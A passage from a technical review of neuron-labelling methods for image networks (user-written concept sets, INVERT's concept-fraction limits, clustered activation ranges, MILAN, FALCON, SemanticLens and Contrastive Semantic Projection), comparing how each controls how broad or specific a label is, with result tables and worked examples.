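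A user who can add concepts might add the answer they hope for. The search provides some protection, because the user can only change the list of concepts it chooses from. Suppose someone suspects that the neuron detects bicycles and adds "bicycle" to the list. The segmentation model marks the bicycles, and the search calculates how well they overlap with the neuron's activity. If the overlap is worse than that of the existing concepts, "bicycle" doesn't enter the label. Adding a concept can't lower the highest possible score, because all the earlier formulas are still available.

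That argument assumes that the regions for the old concepts stay the same, but adding a name gives the segmentation model one more option for every pixel, so those regions can shift, most of all where the model was unsure. La Rosa and Gilpin call this a cascade effect. In their experiments it changed only the concepts that formulas excluded with AND NOT, but they expect larger shifts when an addition greatly improves a set. The search also scores labels only by overlap, so if the segmentation model marks the wrong objects as "bicycle" and the neuron responds to those objects, the search selects the false label.

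### Labels for a bird-recognition network

La Rosa and Gilpin tested their method on the last convolutional layer (2,048 neurons) of a ResNet-50 that recognises bird species. They wrote seven concept sets, covering species, colours, bird shapes, bird parts, coloured parts, part shapes and part patterns. An eighth set held everyday concepts from ADE20K, so that neurons responding to water or sky could get a suitable label.

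The results were compared with those of two alternatives. One used a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary of everyday objects, which included "bird" but no bird species. The other used outlines drawn by people, which were available for ADE20K's scenes but not for the bird photographs. The averages below are for each neuron's highest range of activations.

| Source of the concepts | Share of the active area that the label covers | Share of the label's area that is active | IoU |
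|---|---|---|---|
| User-written sets | 0.188 | 0.131 | 0.077 |
| Fixed everyday vocabulary | 0.674 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| Human outlines of everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.100 | 0.052 |

The labels from the fixed vocabulary seem too broad. They cover two-thirds of the area where the neurons are active, but the neurons are active in only 3% of the area that the labels cover. "Vehicle" had the same problem in the earlier truck example. Labels from the user-written sets cover less of the active area but have a much higher IoU. For the lowest activations, where neurons respond to common things such as water and sky, the fixed vocabulary did slightly better (0.388 against 0.357).

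Labels from the ADE20K scenes were misleading for a different reason. The scenes were unlike any images the bird network was trained on, and the best-matching labels for its strongest activations included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. A high score on unsuitable images is weak evidence of what a neuron does on the kind of images it was trained on.

The size of the improvement depends on the segmentation model. La Rosa and Gilpin's main choice, CAT-Seg, reached an IoU of 0.077 for the highest activations, while the four other models they tested ranged from 0.042 to 0.068. All five beat the fixed vocabulary. La Rosa and Gilpin refined the list while using CAT-Seg and point out that the other models might do better with their own lists, so a list tuned for one model may not work as well with another.

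Separate sets also help when several labels fit. La Rosa and Gilpin labelled neuron 19 in this network both with concepts for whole birds and with concepts for their parts. Searching all the sets together gave the highest IoU, which is enough for a user who wants only the best-fitting label. But a formula can hold only three concepts, so the strongest ones displace others that also match the neuron. Searching one set at a time recovers these, though the fit is slightly worse.

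### Whether people notice the level

La Rosa and Gilpin's study with 100 participants is one of the few to ask people directly about how specific or general labels are. Participants rated relevance, whether the concepts appeared in the images, and "precision". Precision meant how many of a label's concepts matched the level of detail in the active regions, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The analysis excluded three people who finished suspiciously fast.

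For the bird network, the user-written sets scored 3.27 for precision and the fixed vocabulary scored 3.22. La Rosa and Gilpin give no p-value for this comparison, but a gap of 0.05 is negligible given standard deviations of 1.40 and 1.47. The user-written sets' large lead on relevance was statistically significant (p < 0.001 in a two-tailed t-test). For a network that recognises scenes, the user-written sets scored significantly higher for precision, with 3.19 compared to 2.60 for the fixed vocabulary (p < 0.001).

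For the birds, participants found the narrower labels far more useful but didn't find their level of detail a better match. La Rosa and Gilpin suspect the study's design caused this. The fixed vocabulary often gave just one concept, "bird", so participants had to judge whether all or none of the label had the right level of detail. Many chose "all", even for neurons that were active on heads or wings. Each participant also saw a random selection of questions, and some never saw a more detailed label.

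Each average also covers only about seven neurons, because each rating had 20 questions per network, each about a different neuron, split among three methods. No two methods were rated on the same neurons. The relevance result is large enough to take seriously. The precision result mainly shows that people seldom object to a broad but true label when they see it on its own. A better test would be to show people "bird", "albatross" and "bird's wing" for the same neuron and ask which fits best.

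### Gaps, odd categories and effort

Moving up a taxonomy helps less than one might expect. La Rosa and Gilpin labelled 512 neurons of a scene-recognition network twice, once with human outlines and once with regions from the segmentation model. For the highest activations, only 56% of the labels' concepts agreed. To find out how often the disagreement came from a difference in level of generality, they took each concept that appeared only in the label based on human outlines and moved up WordNet to a hypernym shared with a concept in the other label. They merged the two concepts, redrew the regions and repeated the process. Three rounds reduced the list from 150 concepts to 101.

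Differences in level affected 12% of the concepts, and WordNet could unify only a third of these, or 4% of the total. The other 8% were closely related concepts, such as "mountain" and "hill", that occurred together in more than three-quarters of the relevant images. WordNet also couldn't unify "cushion" and "pillow", which most people would treat as near-synonyms. HINT similarly can't handle a concept outside the hierarchy or one narrower than the ImageNet classes at the bottom.

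WordNet also contains levels that hardly anyone uses. La Rosa and Gilpin had to exclude about 40 hypernyms as too general to be meaningful, including "causal agency", "impediment", "tracheophyte" (a plant with internal vessels) and "whole", the concept at the top of HINT's hierarchy. Any method that moves up a taxonomy needs such a list, and whoever writes it must decide how broad a useful label can be. La Rosa and Gilpin also excluded "container" and "furnishing", which a user summarising a network that recognises rooms might well want to keep.

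When the user writes the list, most of the risk shifts to the segmentation model. The model must give every pixel a name from the list, so it mislabels any object that has no suitable name. In one case, it often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin added "background" and "other" to each list for such objects, but these words help only with some models. Most of the models also insert each concept into a fixed phrase such as "a photo of a ...", which suits objects better than patterns or other abstract properties. Small changes in wording can matter. For example, putting "bird's" before the names of parts made the regions more accurate.

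Writing the lists takes work. For the bird network, La Rosa and Gilpin started from the categories that the dataset's annotators had used and still needed several rounds of changes. Specialists in a field without such a list would have to write one. Memory limits the list's length because the model must hold a score for every concept at every pixel, and 10,000 common words would be too many. On a workstation with a single graphics card, marking the bird photographs with all eight sets took about five hours. Labelling then took four to five minutes per neuron, or roughly eight days for the whole layer. For their tests on other datasets, La Rosa and Gilpin used random samples of 50 neurons. Testing a new list on a sample that size would take about four hours after the marking, so a user can correct the list's levels before labelling every neuron.

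## Limiting how narrow or broad a label may be

Even a well-chosen list of candidates usually contains concepts at several levels of generality, and the score determines the level of the chosen label. INVERT lets the user allow only labels that apply to a certain share of the images. In other methods, the length of a formula and the range of activations it has to match also change how general the label is, though less predictably.

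### How INVERT searches

Bykov and colleagues treat each of their 1,473 concepts (the ImageNet classes and their hypernyms) as a function that returns 1 if the concept applies to an image and 0 if it doesn't. A photograph of a garbage truck gets a 1 for "garbage truck", "truck" and "vehicle".

INVERT scores each concept by its AUC and also calculates its concept fraction, T, the share of the probing dataset to which it applies.

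The user sets a minimum for T (called α), a maximum (β), the number of concepts in the formula (L) and the number of formulas to keep at each stage (B). The search then runs as follows:

1. The software adds the negation of every concept, such as "NOT truck", which makes 2,946 building blocks. It discards those with a T outside the limits and keeps the B blocks with the highest AUC.
2. It joins each of these to every building block, once with AND and once with OR. If B is 3, this produces 17,676 new formulas.
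3. It again discards formulas outside the limits and keeps the best B.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the formulas contain L concepts, then outputs the one with the highest AUC.

INVERT works with zeros and ones instead of outlines, so it runs faster than Mu and Andreas's search and is easier to repeat with different limits.

By default, the minimum is 0 and the maximum is 50%, which is also the highest maximum that Bykov and colleagues allow. This cap excludes labels such as "NOT garbage truck", which applies to 99.9% of the ImageNet images.

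### Why a higher minimum gives a broader label

Each ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the validation images, so a T of 0.7% means a label covers seven classes. With a minimum of 0.5%, a label must cover at least five classes, so no single class qualifies in the first step and the search has to start from a hypernym. With a minimum of 1%, even five single classes joined with OR would be too narrow.

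Neuron 88, the ResNet-18 neuron with three vehicle labels in the first section, shows the effect. Its formulas contain three concepts each.

| Minimum T | Label | T | Classes | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% or less | Recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 3 | 0.9601 |
| 0.5% | (Recreational vehicle OR truck) AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 7 | 0.9234 |
| 1% | (Public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car | 1.6% | 16 | 0.8233 |

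The winning label can cover more classes than the minimum requires. With a minimum of five classes, it covered seven, and with a minimum of ten, it covered sixteen. This happens because the search picks the formula with the highest AUC among those that meet the minimum, and each available hypernym covers a fixed number of classes.

The AUC falls because a label's AUC is roughly the average of its classes' AUCs, and the added classes have lower AUCs. (The average is approximate because each class's own AUC also compares it with the label's other classes, but those make up less than 2% of the images here.) The second label keeps the three classes of the first and adds four kinds of truck. These four must have an average AUC of about 0.90 to lower the label's AUC from 0.9601 to 0.9234, so the neuron responds to them nearly as strongly as to the original three. If the third label keeps all seven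 classes of the second, the nine it adds have an average AUC of only about 0.75.

The 0.75 is an average, however, so some classes could be at 0.95 and others near 0.5. Printing the AUC of every class under a proposed hypernym would show which classes the neuron responds to, and the user could then exclude the rest by name.

### How much accuracy breadth costs

Bykov and colleagues measured this trade-off in four networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-18, GoogLeNet, EfficientNet B0 and the vision transformer ViT B/16. They picked 50 neurons at random from each network's second-to-last layer. For each neuron they ran INVERT with formulas of one to five concepts and with minimums of 0, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1%, keeping the best three formulas at each stage.

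In all four networks, the labels with the highest AUC were typically single classes found without a minimum. Raising the minimum lowered the AUC, and longer formulas recovered some of the loss. Longer formulas can combine a hypernym with a class from elsewhere in the taxonomy, or exclude a class that doesn't fit, such as pickups in neuron 88's label.

This result is partly arithmetic. If a label's AUC is close to the average for its classes, a label covering many classes can hardly beat the best single class, whatever the neuron responds to. The trade-off is therefore weak evidence that neurons respond mainly to narrow categories. The size of the drop in AUC is more informative, because if a neuron responds equally to all trucks, the AUC should fall very little when its label widens from one kind of truck to all of them.

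A minimum also forces broad labels on neurons that are narrow. In another experiment, Bykov and colleagues labelled the 1,000 output neurons in each of three ImageNet networks, where the right answer is known because training assigned one class to each neuron. With standard settings, INVERT found the right class for 73.2% of neurons in ResNet-18, 82.2% in GoogLeNet and 86.9% in DenseNet-161. Network Dissection found it for about 19% in each, though it had to use boxes around the objects instead of outlines. With a minimum of 0.2%, INVERT couldn't have returned any of the correct single-class labels.

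INVERT also reports a p-value, the probability of a separation at least this large if the concept were unrelated to the neuron's activation. For a neuron in ViT B/16, Bykov and colleagues tried several minimums, and every resulting label had a p-value below 0.005, while a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35. The test can reject a label unrelated to the neuron, but it doesn't help choose how specific a label should be, because broad labels pass it more easily. With 50,000 images, a label for one class needs an AUC of about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% threshold, while a label for sixteen classes needs only about 0.52. An ordinary p-value also doesn't account for the search having already picked the best of thousands of formulas on the same images.

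### The same limit on different images

T measures how common a concept is in the probing dataset, which only approximates how general the concept is. Among the 1,000 invented images in the first section, garbage trucks appeared in 2%, trucks in 10% and vehicles in 30%, so a minimum of 1% would allow all three labels. On ImageNet, "truck" covers seven classes, or 0.7% of the images, so the same minimum would exclude even that label.

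The same limit can also produce labels of different specificity within one dataset. More than a hundred of the ImageNet classes are breeds of dog, so "dog" applies to over 10% of the images. A minimum of 0.5%, which led to "truck" for neuron 88, would allow any group of five breeds. The same setting would therefore give the user a mid-level word for vehicles but a specialist's word for dogs. To get "dog" as well, the user would have to rerun INVERT with a higher minimum for the neurons that respond to dogs.

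The maximum becomes important when a dataset has a single subject. Every image in the bird collection that La Rosa and Gilpin used shows a bird, so "bird" has a T of 100%, and the maximum would prevent INVERT from ever outputting that unhelpful label.

A minimum can exclude rare concepts that matter to an auditor. Bykov and colleagues added 100 images with written watermarks to the ImageNet photographs, 50 in Chinese and 50 in Latin script. One neuron's label then changed from "African chameleon" to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The network was using the watermark to recognise cartons, which is the kind of faulty cue an auditor looks for. But the Chinese watermarks made up only 0.1% of the enlarged dataset, so a minimum of 0.2% would have ruled out "Chinese text" as a label on its own. Someone looking for such cues should leave the minimum at 0, at least for a first run.

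For other tasks, starting from examples is safer than starting from a percentage. The user can write a few labels at the level of specificity they want, calculate T for each, and set the limits just outside those values. Lowering the maximum should keep labels from becoming too broad, just as the minimum keeps them from becoming too narrow. However, the trade-off experiment varied only the minimum, so it did not test a lower maximum.

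### Formula length

Many methods that produce formulas do not limit the concept fraction, and their main setting is the maximum number of concepts in a formula. Adding a concept with OR broadens the label, while adding one with AND or AND NOT narrows it. If a user raises the maximum without restricting these connectives, the score determines whether labels become broader or narrower.

IoU favours adding concepts with OR. Each added concept brings new area into the label, which increases the intersection where the neuron is active and the union where it isn't. The IoU rises if the ratio of active to inactive pixels in the new area is higher than the current IoU. Single-concept labels in Mu and Andreas's scene-recognition network had an average IoU of about 0.06, so one active pixel for every 16 inactive ones would be enough. AND NOT removes area from the label, which raises the IoU only if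 the ratio in the removed area is lower than the current IoU.

The published labels fit this reasoning. Mu and Andreas found 88 neurons whose labels made sense, and only 10 of those labels used AND NOT to narrow a concept. Widening the label of the sports-ground neuron, first labelled "bullring", raised its IoU from 0.05 with one concept to 0.12 with three and 0.17 with ten.

A higher IoU doesn't guarantee a better label. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) warn that longer formulas can inflate IoU. In their tests on a ResNet-18, lengthening the formulas from one concept to three raised the average IoU from 0.05 to 0.08, but the share of the active area that the label covered rose only from 0.14 to 0.15. Most of the longer formulas joined concepts with OR.

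AUC can have the opposite effect when the images show many things at once. Bykov and colleagues compared AUC with IoU on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using 1,105 concepts from ADE20K. They searched for the labels with the highest IoU and, separately, for those with the highest AUC, then calculated both measures for each set of labels.

| Concepts in the formula | IoU search: IoU | IoU search: AUC | AUC search: IoU | AUC search: AUC |
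|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.837 | 0.006 | 0.896 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.831 | 0.002 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 0.085 | 0.818 | 0.003 | 0.998 |

With a second concept in each label, the AUC search reached an almost perfect score, but its labels' IoU fell by two-thirds. This is probably because AND can select a few images that contain both concepts and happen to activate the neuron strongly. Such a label can have a very high AUC and still leave out nearly everything the neuron responds to. This can't happen with ImageNet's classes, because each image has only one. Anyone who uses longer INVERT formulas on scene photographs should therefore set a minimum concept fraction.

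Longer formulas distinguish neurons from one another. With one concept, only 42% of the different labels that Mu and Andreas obtained belonged to a single neuron, and 15 neurons shared the label "pool table". With three concepts, the share rose to 97%. This increase does not show that the labels became more specific, because 1,105 concepts allow billions of three-concept formulas, and two neurons would rarely share one even if its last concept were little more than noise. A user could allow only OR if longer formulas should broaden the label, or only AND and AND NOT if they should narrow it.

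In the table, using three concepts in a label raises IoU by 0.027, about two-thirds of the increase that Mu and Andreas got from ten. Three is now a common limit, and it keeps the label short enough to read.

### Activation range

The methods that use IoU usually look only at the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. La Rosa and colleagues suspected that this gave a partial picture, because changing the threshold changed the labels. Their method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, divides all of a neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and finds a label for each:

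1. The software collects the neuron's activations at every position in every image.
2. A clustering algorithm, K-means, sorts them into five groups of similar values. The lowest and highest value in each group define its range.
3. For each range, the software marks the regions of the images where the activation falls within it.
4. It searches for the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU for those regions.

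The older search was too slow for this, taking more than an hour for a single range of a single neuron. La Rosa and colleagues sped it up by first calculating an upper bound on each formula's IoU, using the sizes of the concepts' regions, boxes drawn around and inside them, and their known overlap with the neuron's activity. The software then computes the true IoU only for formulas whose upper bound is high enough that they could be the best. Because the bound is never lower than the true IoU, the search still finds the best formula among those it would have considered. The average number of formulas it had to score fell from 39,656 to 129, and the time fell to less than two minutes.

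La Rosa and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The last column of the table gives the share of neurons, in a random sample of 128, whose label for that range was a "default" (explained below).

| Range | IoU | Share of the active area that the label covers | Default labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 37% |
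| 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0% |

The lowest range has the highest IoU, but its labels are mostly meaningless. They tend to be combinations such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across neurons. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, every range got labels of this kind. They concluded that the search returns these default labels when the activations match no concept.

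The high IoU is mostly due to how much of the image the label covers. If a label covers half of the image and the neuron is active in a third of it, their IoU will be about 0.25 by chance. Someone who moves down the ranges to find a broader label will therefore see the IoU rise as the labels lose their meaning. IoU values from different ranges shouldn't be compared directly. Running the method once on an untrained copy of the network would provide a list of default labels to ignore.

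La Rosa and colleagues describe "progressive specialization" in the activation ranges between the lowest, which get default labels, and the highest, which get narrow ones. Within these middle ranges, lower activations match general concepts, such as "building" or "sky", and higher ones match more complex objects. Neuron 455, for example, responds to streets, and its labels describe more specific settings as the activation rises. A user who wants a broader label for such a neuron can use the one from the third or fourth range.

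But a general label from a lower activation range isn't always a broader version of the top label. La Rosa and colleagues observed that lower activations often surround the object that produces the higher ones. If a neuron responds strongly to a tower and weakly to the sky around it, its labels might run from "sky" to "tower", although "sky" isn't a broader category that includes towers. Other neurons respond to unrelated things at different strengths. The labels of neuron 368 included a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. Of the 128 neurons that La Rosa and colleagues inspected by hand, only about 15% responded to related concepts in every range. They caution that these judgements are subjective, and a default label in the lowest range might count as unrelated. Even so, for most neurons it would be risky to assume that the five labels run from general to specific versions of the same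 concept.

The position of the uninformative ranges depends on the layer. The ResNet-18 layer ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so its weakest activations are all close to zero. A DenseNet-161 layer without a ReLU also had negative activations, so its values near zero fell in the middle. Default labels made up 95% of the labels in its third range but 5% in its first and fifth. Strongly negative activations in such a layer may have their own specific label, which a method that uses only the top 0.5% of activations would miss.

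The ranges depend on the clustering algorithm, and the labels depend on the concepts that annotators marked in the probing dataset. La Rosa and colleagues chose five ranges because using more mostly repeated the same labels with lower scores. La Rosa and Gilpin kept the five ranges and the three-concept limit when they replaced human outlines with user-written concept sets. The lowest range still produced defaults, which differed mainly in that "person" replaced "building" as one of the concepts.

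Labels from several ranges can also help a user decide whether to raise INVERT's minimum concept fraction. If the upper ranges give "garbage truck", "trailer truck" and "truck", the neuron probably responds to trucks in general, and a higher minimum should produce a label that reflects this. If they give "windmill", "closet" and "amusement park", a higher minimum will still produce a broad label, but that label will probably describe the neuron poorly.

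## Making a label more specific by removing what is common

INVERT's limits exclude labels that are too broad. Other methods keep broad labels as candidates but lower their scores, either because people use the same phrase for many neurons or because the label also fits similar images that don't activate the neuron.

### Penalising common phrases

People often describe a neuron's images accurately but vaguely. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an AlexNet neuron that responded specifically to text on screens, but that people described as "text". A model that imitated such descriptions would be equally vague, so the paper's captioning method, MILAN, penalises phrases that would be likely for any neuron.

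Hernandez and colleagues collected descriptions of about 20,000 neurons in seven networks. Three people described each neuron after seeing its 15 top-activating images with the active regions marked. The team then trained two models on the descriptions. A captioning model estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would write description d after seeing the active regions E. A language model estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d for any neuron. The difference between their logarithms is the pointwise mutual information (PMI):

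PMI = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

A phrase has a high PMI if seeing the images makes it much more likely than usual. But the full penalty led to clumsy wording, because it also discouraged common words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues therefore added a weight, λ:

score = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

They set λ to 0.2 in all their experiments and scored only the 50 phrases that a beam search with the captioning model found.

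An invented example shows how weak this penalty is. Suppose the captioning model gives "text" a probability of 0.10 and "text on screens" 0.03 for one neuron's images, while across all neurons the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.0005. The longer phrase is 3.3 times less likely than "text" given the images, but 40 times rarer across all neurons. With λ at 1, its rarity makes up for a factor of 40, so the longer phrase wins. With λ at 0.2, its rarity makes up for a factor of only about 2.1 (40 to the power of 0.2), so "text" wins. The longer phrase wins only when λ is above about 0.33.

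Raising λ therefore makes generic wording less likely, but it favours rare phrases, which aren't always specific. "Conveyance" is rarer than "truck" but less specific. Whatever the value of λ, the label must be one of the captioning model's 50 candidates.

Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's descriptions with human ones using BERTScore, which uses embeddings of the words in two texts to measure how similar the texts are. In the table, "captioning alone" leaves out the penalty, and the last column gives the average agreement between people who described the same neuron.

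| Network and training images | Formulas (Mu and Andreas) | Network Dissection | Captioning alone | MILAN | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, scenes | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, scenes | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The penalty improved agreement with human descriptions in all four networks, though only slightly in the last. This is indirect evidence about specificity, because Hernandez and colleagues introduced the penalty to avoid the vagueness of human descriptions and then measured success by similarity to those same descriptions. MILAN's descriptions were also shorter than people's, averaging 2.7 words compared with 4.5, and were sometimes vague, such as "similar color patterns" for things missing from its training data.

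### Removing whole words

MILAN's penalty depends on how people describe other neurons, and it doesn't use contrastive images. Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, used them in a method called FALCON:

1. The software crops the neuron's top-activating images to the active regions. CLIP then finds the five best-matching captions for each crop in LAION-400M, a large collection of captions.
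2. It scores every noun, verb, adjective and noun phrase in these captions. For each image, it takes the similarity of the best-matching caption that contains the word, or 0 if none does, and averages these values over the images.
3. It looks for contrastive images, on which the neuron's activation is below average but the layer's other neurons respond much as they do to the top-activating images.
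4. It extracts words from the contrastive images in the same way and deletes them from the neuron's list.

One neuron's top images showed komondors, white dogs with corded coats. The highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). The contrastive images also produced "white" and "dog", so FALCON deleted both and kept the other four.

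Deleting "dog" makes the label more specific, since other dogs don't activate the neuron. But each word is either kept or deleted, and Bouanani and colleagues object that a word can be partly relevant, so deleting it may make the remaining label less accurate. "White" might be partly relevant if the neuron activates only when the image shows both a white coat and cords. Word lists also treat near-synonyms as unrelated, so deleting "dog" would leave "hound" in place.

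Kalibhat and colleagues showed participants the top-activating and contrastive images for 115 neurons or groups of neurons, and asked them to choose the words that best described the first set but not the second. Participants chose FALCON's words 86.4% of the time, MILAN's 13.5% and Network Dissection's 0.1%. But the question favoured FALCON, because only FALCON had used the contrastive images to write its labels. The result supports the idea that contrast helps to distinguish two sets of images, but it doesn't show that people would prefer FALCON's level of detail when looking at the top images alone.

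FALCON also covers few individual neurons. It needs more than ten images that strongly activate a neuron, and only about 20% of neurons had that many. Even then, some neurons' images had no recognisable theme. Kalibhat and colleagues therefore also labelled groups of neurons, using images that activated every neuron in the group. One neuron responded to both fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals, but the images that also activated a second neuron showed only morels. The narrower label describes the pair, so it doesn't help someone who needs a label for the first neuron.

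### Comparing embeddings

Embeddings make it possible to remove part of a concept instead of a whole word. The starting point is SemanticLens, described in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, which crops a neuron's top-activating images (30 by default) and averages their embeddings into one vector. It scores each candidate label by the cosine similarity between this vector and the label's embedding, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It then subtracts from each score the vector's similarity to an empty phrase, such as "a photo of" with no object.

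Subtracting the similarity to the empty phrase does not affect how specific the winning label is. For a given neuron, that similarity is the same for every candidate label, so their order does not change. The subtraction only helps determine whether the best label fits well enough to use.

The candidate list therefore largely determines how specific a label can be. The standard SemanticLens list mixes general and specific terms, such as "animal", "mammal" and "dog", or "food", "fruit" and "apple". It contains no dog breeds, so a neuron that responds to a single breed cannot get a label narrower than "dog". This may be one reason so many of the ResNet-50's neurons share that label.

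The list also affects how SemanticLens compares with other methods. The SemanticLens team tested labels for 200 neurons in the last layer of a ResNet-50 by measuring the neurons' responses to generated pictures. They rescaled the responses so that the weakest label on the list scored 0 and the strongest scored 1. With ImageNet's class names, INVERT scored 0.80, SemanticLens 0.75 and CLIP-Dissect 0.71. With a list that included many object parts, SemanticLens scored 0.49, CLIP-Dissect 0.45 and INVERT 0.28. The team suggests that cropping helps with small parts. On three older VGG networks with ImageNet's names, SemanticLens scored below both other methods.

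### Removing a direction

Bouanani and colleagues extended SemanticLens with Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), which subtracts the part of each image's embedding that it shares with a similar image:

1. The software takes the neuron's 30 top-activating images. For each one, it finds the most similar image, according to CLIP, among those that activate the neuron below its average for the probing dataset.
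2. It measures how much the embedding of the top image points in the direction of its contrastive partner, and subtracts a share of that part. The share, γ (gamma), runs from 0 to 1.
3. It adds up the 30 adjusted embeddings, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and picks the candidate label that matches the sum best.

With all embeddings scaled to length 1, the adjusted embedding for one pair is:

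v = p − γ (p · n) n

Here p is the embedding of the top-activating image, n is that of its contrastive partner, and the dot gives their cosine similarity.

Take the carton neuron that got the label "cat". Suppose that "carton" and "cat" are directions at right angles, that the top image is 0.6 carton plus 0.8 cat, and that the contrastive image is pure cat. The similarity between the two images is then 0.8, and the adjusted embedding is:

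v = 0.6 carton + 0.8 (1 − γ) cat

| γ | Score for "carton" | Score for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

"Cat" scores higher below 0.25, the two labels tie at 0.25, and "carton" scores higher above it. Unlike FALCON, CSP can reduce the influence of "cat" without deleting the word.

Real concepts are rarely at right angles. For any label t, the score from one pair is:

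score = (p · t) − γ (p · n)(n · t)

The second term reduces the score of any label that resembles the contrastive image, including the correct one. Bouanani and colleagues call this problem over-projection and found it in a sparse autoencoder unit that responds to elephants. Its contrastive images showed other animals in similar places. With γ at 1, CSP removed so much of the animal content that it chose "elephant tree", a plant, whereas with γ at 0.5 it chose "African elephant".

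Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the top image has a similarity of 0.8 to "elephant", 0.5 to "elephant tree" and 0.7 to the contrastive image. The contrastive image has a similarity of 0.6 to "elephant", because both are animals, but only 0.1 to "elephant tree". With γ at 0.5, "elephant" scores 0.59 and "elephant tree" scores 0.47, so "elephant" is chosen. With γ at 1, the scores drop to 0.38 and 0.43, so "elephant tree" is chosen instead.

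### Contrast when writing labels

Contrastive images can also help a vision-language model propose candidate labels. Bouanani and colleagues showed InternVL models with 8 to 38 billion parameters one grid of nine top-activating images and another of their nine contrastive partners. They asked the models for three concepts, of up to four words each, that were present in every image in the first grid and absent from the second. For comparison, the models also wrote labels from the first grid alone.

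The contrastive labels were more varied and matched activations better. The correlation with activations increased most, by 18%, for the largest InternVL3 model. Across the models, the labels' similarity to the top-activating images rose by 1.0% and their similarity to the contrastive images fell by 0.6%. Both changes are small but in the intended direction.

In one case, the top-activating images showed women in various settings and the contrastive images mostly showed men. The labels from the first grid described people's activities, while the contrastive labels consistently mentioned women. The contrast corrected which property the label named, rather than making the activity more specific.

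### Contrast when choosing labels

To test CSP itself, Bouanani and colleagues labelled 200 units from each of four sources: a ResNet-50, a ResNet-101 and two sparse autoencoders trained on a CLIP model. All the methods in the table took their labels from the ImageNet-21k class names. The figures are the average response to generated pictures of the label, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Units | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens | Linear Explanations | CSP, γ = 0.5 | CSP, γ = 1 |
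|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.1 | 28.2 | 31.0 | 31.2 | 34.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 36.2 | 35.3 | 34.6 | 37.4 | 37.1 |
| Autoencoder, top-k | 53.2 | 50.4 | 53.7 | 57.3 | 57.2 |
| Autoencoder, standard | 33.4 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 32.3 | 34.7 |

CSP with γ at 1 beat all three alternatives on every set of units. Its lead on the ResNet-101 was small compared with the standard errors of about 2 points, but across all units, its lead over each alternative was statistically significant (p < 0.001). CSP was also scored on correlation with activations across ordinary photographs, which covers weaker responses too. It scored 0.24, about the same as CLIP-Dissect and below Linear Explanations.

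Better candidate labels helped at least as much as better scoring. On the ResNet-50, CSP's average response rose from 34.4% to 39.1% when the candidate list also included labels a vision-language model wrote from the top images alone. Labels written with contrastive images raised it further, to 41.2%, so most of the improvement came from having new candidates rather than from using contrastive images to write them.

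Bouanani and colleagues also varied γ in steps of 0.1. On the ResNet-50, the response rose steadily from 28.2% at γ = 0 to 34.4% at γ = 1. On the top-k autoencoder, it rose from 50.4% to a peak of 58.4% at 0.9, then fell to 57.2%.

Simpler ways of using the same contrastive images worked less well than CSP. One, a gradual version of FALCON's deletion, subtracted each label's similarity to the contrastive images from its similarity to the top images and reached 29.6% on the ResNet-50. Another subtracted the average contrastive embedding from the average top embedding and reached 28.4%, hardly better than using no contrast. CSP may do better because it compares images in pairs and subtracts more where the two images are more alike.

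### Skin lesions

Specialist images are harder to contrast because they resemble one another. Bouanani and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a CLIP model adapted to skin lesions and labelled 64 of its units, using 16 pairs of images for each. The original list of candidate labels contained only eight diagnoses, so they had GPT-5.2 write more. To judge each label, they used a second dermatology model to score how well it matched each image, then measured how those scores correlated with the unit's activations.

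| Method | Diagnoses only | Plus labels from top images | Plus labels from both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| SemanticLens | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Linear Explanations | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| CSP, γ = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

CSP with γ at 0.5 scored highest, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was only about the size of the standard error (0.02), so the experiment doesn't establish that CSP is better for these images. The drop at γ = 1 is consistent with how similar the top-activating and contrastive images were (0.96 on average). For a pair that similar, removing the whole shared direction leaves an embedding only 28% of its original length, so small differences between the images determine the label.

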